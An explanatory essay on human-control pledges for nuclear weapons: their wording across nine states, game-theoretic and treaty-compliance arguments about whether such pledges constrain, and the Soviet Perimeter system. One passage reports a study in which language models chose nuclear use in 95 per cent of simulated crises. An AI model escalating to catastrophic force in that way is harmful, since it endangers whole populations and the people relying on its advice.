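# Do pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons constrain states?

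## What the nuclear-armed states have promised

A human-control pledge is a state's public statement that humans will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a pledge, or something close to it, since 2022. Five are the nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognizes: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The other two, India and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. Israel and North Korea have no entry in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Washington-based Arms Control Association's list of pledges, which was last reviewed in July 2026.

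In January 2021, shortly before the first pledges, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended that key states affirm as policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Governments have since worded their pledges quite differently, and these differences matter to whether a pledge can constrain a state, meaning make it act differently than it would have without the pledge. Understanding them requires a rough idea of how a nuclear order comes about.

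### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state monitors its nuclear weapons, orders their use or holds them back. Suppose another state launches a missile. Satellites detect the heat of its engines, radars track its flight, and computers turn the signals into a warning. Duty officers judge whether the warning is genuine and pass it upward. The leader hears about the apparent attack and the options for responding, then decides what to do. An order to fire travels over protected links to a launch crew, who check that it is authentic and carry it out. AI could be used at several points in this chain. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, singles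 out three: strategic warning, where software would search sensor data for signs of an attack; targeting, where it would help find targets and guide weapons to them; and decision support, where it would gather information, filter it or make recommendations, but not order anything itself.

Who sits in the middle of the chain depends on the country. In the United States it is the president. In India only the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, may authorize nuclear use. China publishes little about this, but *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites an American report that a Chinese order would most likely go directly from the top military command in Beijing to the launch units. The meaning of the term NC3 also varies. In Chinese usage, according to Su and colleagues, it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical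 command systems, while the American definition includes situational awareness, planning, decision making and the direction of forces.

The time states have to decide also varies. The U.S. Department of Defense said in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation, and that the United States does not rely on launching its missiles while under attack. By contrast, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting of May 2025 his country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues argue that such episodes give Pakistan a strong incentive to add AI that would speed up its response.

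The debate about what people should do in this chain often distinguishes between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop." A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person authorizes the action, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. For example, a relay that holds a launch order until an officer releases it has a human in the loop. If the relay instead forwards the order after two minutes unless an officer cancels it, it has a human on the loop. In 2012, the US military adopted its own definition of "human in the loop" for weapons that engage targets. The Arms Control Association explains that this definition requires a human operator to select and authorize the specific targets. It fits a gun or a drone better than a warning network, which does not engage targets.

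Decision support is a bigger problem for both phrases. A leader who reads a machine's assessment and then gives the order is in the loop on any definition, even if the assessment was false and the leader had no way to tell. Su and colleagues warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically and mistake it for their own judgement. The best-known false alarm shows how much can depend on someone far below the leader. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported an incoming American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He had no authority to launch anything and worked at the warning stage, before any decision about nuclear use had reached a leader.

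### The texts

The United Kingdom made the first pledge in the Arms Control Association's list. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised to keep British nuclear weapons under human political control, however it might use AI in its strategic systems, and urged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. France and the United States soon did so in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which they and the United Kingdom submitted for the August 2022 NPT review conference, a periodic meeting where the treaty's members review how it is working. Human control is the seventh of the paper's measures to reduce nuclear risk, and the three governments introduced it with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy". The Pentagon included a version of this promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, in a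 passage on how the United States guards against accidental or unauthorized launch.

The Blueprint for Action of September 2024, set out in full in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), repeats the joint paper's wording almost unchanged. REAIM is a series of summits on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul summit, 61 states supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Four of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan. China took part in the ministerial dialogue but chose not to support the document, according to the news report *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). India did not endorse it either. The organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine,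 as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) noted.

China made its pledge two months later, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported the White House's announcement that both leaders had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before (The American Presidency Project has his remarks). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the point, so the pledge appears in both governments' accounts.

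The later statements came from single governments. China returned to the subject in November 2025 in a State Council Information Office white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. India spoke at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026, and the United States and Russia both addressed the matter in their national reports to the 2026 NPT review conference. France referred back to the 2022 commitment in its own report. Britain's position has not changed. The defence minister Luke Pollard later repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, as reported in UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*.

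| Date | State | Where | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | UK government, Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| August 2022 (paper dated 29 July) | France, United Kingdom, United States | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, joint working paper for the NPT review conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
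| October 2022 | United States | U.S. Department of Defense, Nuclear Posture Review | a "human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" on starting and ending nuclear use |
| September 2024 | 61 states, including the United States, United Kingdom, France and Pakistan | REAIM, Blueprint for Action | "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement", with the same scope as the joint paper of 2022 |
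| November 2024 | United States, China | Biden–Xi meeting in Lima, White House text in Reuters | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2024–25 | Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI, in Arms Control Association | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions—a principle Pakistan supports" |
| November 2025 | China | White paper on arms control, in Saalman | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
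| February 2026 | India | Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, in Arms Control Association | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | United States | National report to the NPT review conference, in Arms Control Association | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |
| 2026 | Russia | National report to the NPT review conference, in Arms Control Association (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |

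### What the words cover

The largest difference in the table is between the Lima phrase, "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, and the phrase in the joint paper and the Blueprint, "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. Software in a warning system might combine satellite and radar data, rate the probability of an attack at 97 per cent and offer the leader three responses. If the leader picks one and orders it without an officer first examining the rating, the state has kept its promise under the Lima wording, because a human made the decision. Under the joint paper's wording it probably has not, since rating an attack is surely an action critical to informing the decision, and no human controlled it. The broader phrase also covers Petrov's post, which the Lima phrase leaves out, and the people and machines that transmit the order and carry it out.

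Even the broader phrase does not exclude AI from any step. An officer glancing at a screen before passing the rating on might count as "involvement", and the three governments did not say which actions are "critical". Su and colleagues found in 2025 that states in general had not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight. In 2022 the Pentagon promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, but the 2026 report omits those four words. The new sentence still covers informing and executing, and the administration announced no change of policy, so the cut may be only editorial. But an official who wanted to automate one step in the warning process could more easily reconcile that with the new wording.

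Other governments' wording fits neither pattern. Britain's phrase "political control" suggests control by ministers, but doesn't specify what happens at the stages where officers and software handle the data. India's phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include decisions about alert levels or deployment, though Misri's sentence does not cover gathering the information used to make them. Pakistan supported a principle that it attributed to other states, which is slightly weaker than a promise about its own forces, but it also endorsed the Blueprint. Russia's report refers to human involvement and judgement, with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. Giving humans a "decisive role" does not exclude some role for something else.

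China's white paper is the hardest to classify. Saalman reads it as a return to an older and more general formula. In a 2021 position paper at the United Nations, China had already asked for human control over "relevant weapon systems" and for efforts to ensure that humans could suspend them at any time. Being able to suspend a system is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. Nuclear weapons may well be among the relevant systems, but the white paper's sentence on human control does not mention them, and Saalman notes that China's definition of "human control" remains unclear. The Chinese government has not withdrawn what Xi affirmed in Lima, and that one sentence from a bilateral meeting is still its most specific nuclear pledge.

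All of these are political statements, not treaties, and none provides for inspections. The Blueprint is legally non-binding, as Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The US Congress has written a variant of the American pledge into a defence statute, but that is domestic law, which other states cannot enforce. The nuclear powers also lack agreed terms. Russia, commenting on the UN resolution, called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear definition in international law. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

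REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026), the successor to the Blueprint, has no nuclear clause, unlike the Blueprint. Its nearest equivalent is a general line that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, with the degree of human involvement depending on context, function and risks. The drafters said they were building on the Blueprint, so the omission does not repeal the earlier clause.

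### The dispute

Skeptics argue that nobody can check whether states keep these pledges, because the software and procedures involved are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. They also argue that the pledges don't constrain states, because no leader wants to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so each state is promising only what it already intended to do.

Defenders of the pledges reply that repeated statements build a norm, a shared standard of conduct that states feel bound to follow or at least to justify departing from. They argue that the pledges also bind the officials who write military requirements and the companies that supply the systems, and that they open talks between rivals. Sullivan presented the Lima statement as proof that the United States and China could manage risk together while competing. Finally, defenders argue that the pledges show how governments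 could agree on red lines for advanced AI, meaning specific uses or behaviours that they rule out whatever the benefit.

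## What it means for a promise to constrain

Critics of the human-control pledges often dismiss them as costless signaling. The phrase combines the charge that making a pledge requires no sacrifice with the charge that breaking it brings no penalty. Either can be true without the other. A president can promise on television in a few seconds never to let a computer launch missiles, but may face severe consequences if a newspaper later reports that a computer can do so. A government that moves troops to a border to prove its resolve spends a great deal immediately, but can then order them home with little further loss.

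Whether a pledge constrains a state depends most directly on the penalty for breaking it. Whatever the state gave up to make the pledge is already gone when it decides whether to keep it, so that sacrifice gives it no reason to comply. The sacrifice does affect whether anyone should believe the pledge.

### When cheap talk informs

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoffs, whatever the sender then does. Such a message can still matter a good deal, because people respond to what they hear and their responses affect the sender (Farrell and Rabin 1996, *Cheap Talk*).

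Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer doesn't know, and has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. If Sally would be miserable in the demanding job with low ability and bored in the undemanding one with high ability, she has no reason to lie, so she tells the employer her ability and the employer believes her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability in either case, and the employer would learn nothing from her claim.

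Most diplomacy falls between these extremes. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when their interests overlap only in part. They found that the sender reports, in effect, only the range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

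An invented example shows why. Suppose officers check some share of the steps in a state's warning chain, and a rival considers every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The government wants the rival to believe a figure 10 points above the true one. Exact figures would be useless, because the government would add 10 points, the rival would learn to subtract them, and the government would then add 20. Suppose instead that the government says only "low" or "high", and the rival takes "low" to mean a share below 30 per cent. The rival then guesses 15 on hearing "low" and 65 on hearing "high". A government with a true share of 20 wants the rival to guess 30. "Low" misses that by 15 points and "high" by 35, so the government truthfully says "low". The cutoff is 30 because a government with exactly that share would be equally well served by either message. No finer set of messages would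 be credible in this example, and no message at all would be credible if the government wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more.

This logic may partly explain why the real pledges are vague. A phrase like "human control" may be about as specific as rivals with partly opposed interests can credibly be. Governments also have other reasons to be vague, including secrecy and the need to get several foreign ministries to agree on a text.

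A listener can also ignore cheap talk. If the employer ignores what Sally says, she has no reason to say one thing rather than another, so her words carry no information and the employer is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when people share a language and have no motive to lie, because listeners normally start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. But nuclear rivals share less of a language. China and the United States don't mean quite the same thing by NC3, and China's definition of "human control" remains unclear.

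The pledges also concern future conduct, while Sally was reporting a fact about herself. For statements of intention, Farrell and Rabin use two tests of credibility. A statement is self-signaling if only a speaker who means it would want it believed. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant", said to a friend the speaker wants to eat with, passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both, because each player gains by defecting whatever the other does.

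Whether a human-control pledge is credible depends on why a state might want to automate. If it would automate only because it feared that a rival's automated forces could strike before its own leaders could respond, mutual pledges resemble the stag hunt. Two hunters do best if both hunt the stag (9 points each). If only one does, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8 points for catching rabbits. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. A hunter who says "I'll hunt the stag" and is believed has good reason to do it, so the message is self-committing. It isn't self-signaling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits would also prefer the other to hunt the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from this that talk is useless in the game. Farrell and Rabin see merit in his argument but suspect that talk would help a good deal in practice.

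A pledge could constrain a state without any penalty for breaking it if the state's reason to automate its launch procedures depends on whether its rival automates. State A's pledge would reassure state B, B would leave its own launch procedures in human hands, and A would then lose its reason to automate. If automation benefited A whatever B did, the pledge would not have this effect.

A state's motive for automating nuclear retaliation also affects what others can infer if it doesn't make the pledge. A state that automated to deter an attack would want its enemies to know, so it would have little reason to make a pledge that denied it. A state that automated secretly to gain speed would readily make the pledge anyway. Even with no penalty for lying, a pledge can therefore distinguish a state that keeps humans in control from one that automated for deterrence, but not from one that automated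 secretly for speed.

### Paying at once and paying later

When talk alone won't persuade, a state can send a costly signal, which is credible because a sender who didn't mean it would find it too costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to do this. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for going back on a public commitment. Fearon has domestic audiences in mind, though foreign governments may also penalize the leader. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on the search for credibility, traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was working on how the United States could credibly threaten war over distant interests.

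Sunk costs reveal something about the sender but don't change its later choices, since the money is spent either way. Tying hands does change those choices, by attaching a penalty to one of them. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars of international relations had often confused signaling with commitment before Fearon separated them. Critics of the nuclear pledges repeat the confusion when they infer that a pledge can't bind because it was easy to make. Some acts both sink costs and tie hands, as when a government spends heavily on a deployment that it would then be embarrassed to withdraw.

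Nearly all the human-control pledges fall at the low end of the first scale. No government had to dismantle a system, hire more warning officers or admit inspectors to make one. Such steps would have been sunk costs, and a state that secretly planned to automate would have given up more by taking them than a state that did not. The American statute comes closest to an exception, because Congress had to pass it and an administration that wanted to automate would have to get it repealed or defy it.

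These pledges are harder to place on the second scale, the consequences of breaking them. China's behavior in 2024 is weak evidence that at least one government thinks such pledges have consequences. In September it declined to support the REAIM Blueprint, which has a broad clause on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, and two months later it affirmed the narrower Lima sentence. If China could have signed and broken either text without consequences, it would have had little reason to prefer one. But it may have objected to something else in the Blueprint, or to the forum.

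### Constraining or screening

Even if every state with a human-control pledge kept it for the next twenty years, that would be almost no evidence that the pledges had worked, since the states might have behaved the same way without them. Political scientists have argued over this problem in the study of treaties since the 1990s. The rival explanation for good compliance is screening, in which only states that already intend to comply make the commitment.

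Governments choose which treaties to sign and may choose ones that require little change, so compliance alone doesn't show that a treaty constrains them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The musicians make equally few mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the fact that orchestras that rehearse less choose easier pieces.

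Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth of cooperation by how far states must change their conduct to comply, compared with how they would have behaved if the treaty didn't exist. Deeper treaties give states more to gain by cheating and so need stronger enforcement. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to uphold a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't uphold a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

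A spotless compliance record can be a sign that a treaty required very little, and arms control provides some of the best examples. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the early 1970s froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at a time when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of such missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent by 1985. Both sides could comply while carrying out much of what they had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more, and compliance was worse. It let navies convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came out closer to 36,000, and Japan broke the rules repeatedly, often in secret.

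By this standard the human-control pledges look shallow. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States described their own pledges as consistent with long-standing policy. But Downs and colleagues admit that their measure is crude. They suggest that when nobody can estimate what states would have done without a treaty, analysts use the status quo at signing or the trend leading up to it. These two baselines can give very different answers for a technology that is still improving. A promise not to automate launch requires no change on the day a state makes it, but could require a large change fifteen years later if automation has become cheap and rivals have sped up their own forces.

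#### The dispute over Article VIII

Some of the most careful work on separating screening from constraint is about the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept Article VIII of the treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these states were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than similar states that hadn't accepted the article. She argued that returning to restrictions would do more damage to a state's reputation once it had accepted.

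Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reached a different conclusion from the same data, which cover up to 133 countries yearly from 1967 to 1997. Countries that signed began to change about four years beforehand, when the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. From then on, they already behaved like countries that had signed. This was partly because the IMF usually pressed countries to drop their restrictions before urging them to sign. Comparing signers with other countries therefore mixes any effect of signing with the differences that led some countries to sign.

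Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure, and a government's commitment to open markets is hard to measure. So von Stein estimated three equations together, one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signer restricts payments, and one for whether a non-signer does. She allowed the unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restricting. Among signers the correlation was about −0.53, which means that the unmeasured influences that led countries to sign also tended to make them less likely to restrict payments. After accounting for this, she found that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect in later years. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that the standard method had credited to the treaty.

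Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accept that treaties screen, but argue that this isn't evidence against treaties also constraining. A government may sign because it intends to comply, later face a temptation it hadn't foreseen, and resist because it has staked its reputation. They also offer a different explanation for the four years of good behaviour before signing. A government that expects to be held to a promise has reason to make sure first that it can keep it, so some of the improvement may be an effect of the treaty.

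Their statistical objection is that von Stein changed several things at once and credited the whole difference to selection. When they reran her model with the crucial correlations set to zero, which removed the correction for unseen motives, the estimated effects were 14 and 16 points in the first two years, compared with 10 and 13 with the correction. Most of the drop from Simmons's original figure came from other choices, especially how to handle the passage of time. They also report a technical flaw in von Stein's estimator that they consider serious enough to reject its results.

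They then tried to match each of 66 cases of a country signing with a similar case from 1,634 six-year periods without a signature. Matches had to have the same record of restrictions over the preceding four years and similar values on variables such as income, trade and openness to capital. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. A year after signing, the signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

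That interval runs from a trivial effect to an enormous one, and Simmons and Hopkins concede that matching can't remove the influence of a motive the data don't capture. Still, the exchange shows that evidence of screening is not by itself evidence against constraint. Neither method carries over easily to nuclear weapons. Researchers on Article VIII had thousands of yearly observations of publicly visible conduct, and hundreds of violations. Seven states have made something like a human-control pledge, what they do inside their command systems is secret, and no breach is on record. The pledges are also political statements rather than treaties, and Simmons and Hopkins argue that a treaty puts more of a government's reputation at stake than a policy declaration does.

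The screening argument is harder to make for the nuclear pledges. In von Stein's account, Article VIII screens because the political effort of qualifying deters governments that don't mean to comply. Joining the nuclear pledges took almost no effort. If breaking them also had no consequences, a state planning to automate in secret could join as easily as any other, and membership would do little to separate sincere states from insincere ones. A skeptic can still argue that there is nobody to keep out because no state wants to automate, but the pledges can't prove what states want.

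### A small model

Simple arithmetic helps show how a state can keep a promise without being constrained by it. Let *b* be the state's net gain from automating the launch of its nuclear weapons, leaving aside the promise. Faster retaliation raises *b*, and the danger of an accidental war lowers it. If the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, *b* is negative. Let *c* be what the state would lose by breaking its promise.

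Without a pledge, the state automates if *b* is above zero, and with one, it automates only if *b* is above *c*. The pledge therefore changes what the state does only when *b* lies between zero and *c*. If *b* is below zero, the state doesn't want to automate anyway, and if *b* is above *c*, it breaks the pledge.

Suppose, with invented odds, that *b* has a 95 per cent chance of being below zero, a 4 per cent chance of lying between zero and *c*, and a 1 per cent chance of exceeding *c*. The state then keeps humans in control 99 per cent of the time. It would have done so 95 per cent of the time without the pledge, so the pledge raises that rate by only 4 percentage points.

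Those 4 percentage points are easy to undervalue. The pledge stops the state in four out of every five cases where it is tempted to automate, and automating would give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. But an observer who sees only the 99 per cent can't tell this pledge from one that does nothing.

To see how the odds of temptation and *c* matter, suppose that whenever *b* is above zero, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, in arbitrary units. The share of cases in which the pledge makes the difference is then the chance of temptation multiplied by *c*/10, for *c* up to 10. Setting *c* to 8 reproduces the first example.

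| Chance that the state is tempted (*b* above 0) | Cost of breaking the pledge (*c*) | Pledge prevents automation | State automates anyway | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 2 | 1% | 4% | 96% |
| 5% | 0 | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 8 | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% | 40% | 60% |

The third and fourth rows illustrate the orchestra problem. A state can break the pledge in the third row without consequence, and the pledge has no effect. Yet its compliance rate is higher than that of the pledge in the fourth row, which prevents automation in 40 per cent of cases.

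The expected loss from breaking a pledge, *c*, depends partly on the chance of discovery. A state that would lose 8 units if exposed, but sees only a one-in-four chance of exposure, has a *c* of 2. The pledge's wording also affects *c*, because a state loses nothing for an act the pledge doesn't prohibit. The Lima phrase covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, so a state could automate the assessment of an incoming attack without breaking the pledge, and *c* would be zero.

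The value of *b* can also change over time. A government may make its pledge when automation looks reckless, then find ten years later that a rival's new missiles have cut its warning time to a few minutes. If *b* has risen from −5 to 3, a pledge with a *c* of 8 that previously had no effect now constrains the government. Von Stein's results are discouraging, since she concludes that Article VIII did little to restrain states once the conditions that had led them to sign were gone. Simmons and Hopkins would expect a stronger effect. In the stag-hunt case, the pledge would lower *b* itself by making the rival less threatening and automation less attractive.

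### Who would make a leader pay?

Whether a promise constrains a leader then depends on the size of *c*, and much of the theory assumes that *c* comes from audiences. Audience costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect a large penalty avoid the situations that would bring it on. Michael Tomz avoided this problem with survey experiments, published in 2007. He gave Americans a story in which one country invades another and the US president ends up doing nothing. In one version the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out. In the other he had threatened to use force and then backed down. The outcome was the same, so any difference in approval came from the broken threat. People who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president more, and their disapproval was greater the further he had escalated before backing down.

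Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in 2011 that such costs seldom matter in real crises. Leaders prefer to keep their options open, so they rarely make threats clear enough to bind them. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier.

Both objections apply to the nuclear pledges. The pledges are worded loosely enough that a government could easily argue it had kept its promise. And if voters learned that a computer could launch their country's missiles, most of their anger would probably be about the computer. A leader who had never promised anything would face that anger too, so in the model it belongs in *b*, as one of the drawbacks of automation. Only the extra anger at the broken promise counts towards *c*. Tomz's design would work well for measuring that extra anger. Researchers would tell two groups that the government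 has automated part of its launch system, and tell only one of them about an earlier pledge.

His results don't apply directly to pledges on human control, though. The press widely reports a threat to repel an invasion, and it also reports a failure to carry the threat out. A sentence in a working paper for a treaty conference reaches almost no voters, and a breach of it might stay hidden for decades. In China and Russia, where leaders don't face competitive elections, the audience would have to be officials, the armed forces or other governments. For most of these pledges, the people able to punish a breach are probably specialists: legislators on defence committees, allied governments, and rivals deciding whether to believe the next promise.

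### Signs that a pledge constrains

Constraint and screening both predict continued human control over nuclear weapons, so observing it can't distinguish between them. Repeated pledges can't either, because a state that never wanted to automate gives up little by repeating one. The following kinds of evidence would be more informative.

- A state changes its plans. It cancels, delays or redesigns a system after making the pledge, and the change isn't one that cost, technical failure or a new government would explain. If the change came before the pledge, screening is the likelier explanation, although Simmons and Hopkins's point about anticipation means that it isn't the only one.
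- A state keeps its pledge when keeping it has become inconvenient, for instance after a rival has shortened its warning time. The comparison would be stronger if a state in a similar position without a pledge went ahead and automated. With only nine nuclear-armed states, such a pair may never turn up.
- A state gives something up in order to comply, such as a faster response or the money for extra staff, that it would otherwise have kept.
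- Officials cite the pledge as their reason for rejecting an option, in budget documents, military requirements, contracts or testimony. Private records are better evidence than speeches, because a speech may only dress up a decision made on other grounds.
- Governments bargain hard over the wording, refuse to sign, or quietly narrow a text later. This suggests that they expect the words to cost them something, but it doesn't show that the words have changed what they do.
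- A suspected breach brings a penalty, or at least sends the accused government looking for a justification. A government that sees no need to explain itself probably expects *c* to be close to zero.
- A rival alters its own forces or procedures because it believes the pledge. This is the one route by which a pledge with no penalty attached could still constrain the state that made it, and to show it a researcher would have to trace the rival's decision back to the pledge and not to a general improvement in relations.

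## Whether states promised only what they already wanted

Skeptics argue that pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons change nothing, even if every state keeps them fully. In their view, no nuclear-armed state intends to give a machine the authority to launch, so promising not to do so doesn't change what any state does.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is about what nine governments want, and the evidence for it is good for some and poor for others. The second may be false because governments change their minds, even though it sounds obvious.

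### Why leaders would refuse anyway

Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima "low-hanging fruit". Christopher Ford, who ran arms control policy at the US State Department in 2020, argues that if there is any power leaders would refuse to hand to a computer, it is the power to start a nuclear war. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use more AI in its nuclear planning, but he also thinks responsible nuclear powers clearly can't let a computer decide to use the weapons. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in 2025 that AI would speed up decisions there but remain subordinate to human authority.

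American practice before 2022 also suggests that the United States promised only what it already wanted. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States always designed its system so that the president would make the decision. He adds that the government could have fed a nuclear war plan into a computer long ago, without AI. This practice is better evidence than a speech because the United States kept people in charge for decades without having pledged to.

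Chris McGuire, the other guest in that interview, worked at the White House in mid-2021 and suggested then that the government rule out AI for nuclear decisions. He remembers that Pentagon officials found this weird and asked, "Why would anyone do that?" He says the commitment got into the Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. Officials who were planning to automate the launch order would surely have fought it. McGuire also thinks the United States would gain little from automation, because its forces train to carry out a president's order and it has planned extensively for an attack that kills the leadership. Removing the president from the process would save a few very stressful minutes but add a great deal of risk.

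Recent tests of AI give leaders another reason to keep it out of nuclear launch decisions. In a King's College London study, language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time in simulated international crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites that result, but argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats.

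In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026) disputes the charge that the Lima statement was easy to reach. He grants that hardly any reasonable person would hand nuclear weapons to AI, but argues that nothing is easy to negotiate with the Chinese government. Beijing distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and talks with Washington on the subject would visibly separate China's position from Russia's. The statement took more than a year to negotiate.

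Sullivan responds to a somewhat different criticism by explaining why the sentence was hard to get. He doesn't claim that it changed what either government would do with its nuclear weapons, and he agrees with the skeptics that no sensible leader wants to automate the launch decision.

Their argument that states promised only what they already wanted is easiest to defend when it concerns the launch order alone. McGuire insists that AI must be used throughout American NC3 and expects huge benefits in early warning. Yet the 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States extends human control to "all actions critical to informing" a decision on nuclear use. Read strictly, that clause promises restraint in an area where American officials want more automation. The argument therefore fits the Lima sentence much better than the 2022 pledge, unless the three governments understood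 "critical" so narrowly that the clause rules nothing out.

### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

No state is known to have come closer to automating a nuclear launch than the Soviet Union. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, stayed off until someone activated it. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

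Ford describes Perimeter as more automatic, apparently designed to launch Moscow's remaining arsenal by itself once it had confirmed nuclear strikes and lost contact with the General Staff. He believes Russia still has it in service, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

If Ford is right about the official in the bunker, one nuclear-armed state has already given a machine the authority to launch, but if Schwartz and Horowitz are right, a person kept the final decision and the machine determined who that person would be. Perimeter would then satisfy the Lima wording, since a human decides to use the weapons. It would probably fail the joint paper's wording, because software alone concludes that the leaders are dead, and the official has little else to go on. Once the official hears that nuclear weapons have exploded and that Moscow is silent, the decision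 to launch may be a formality.

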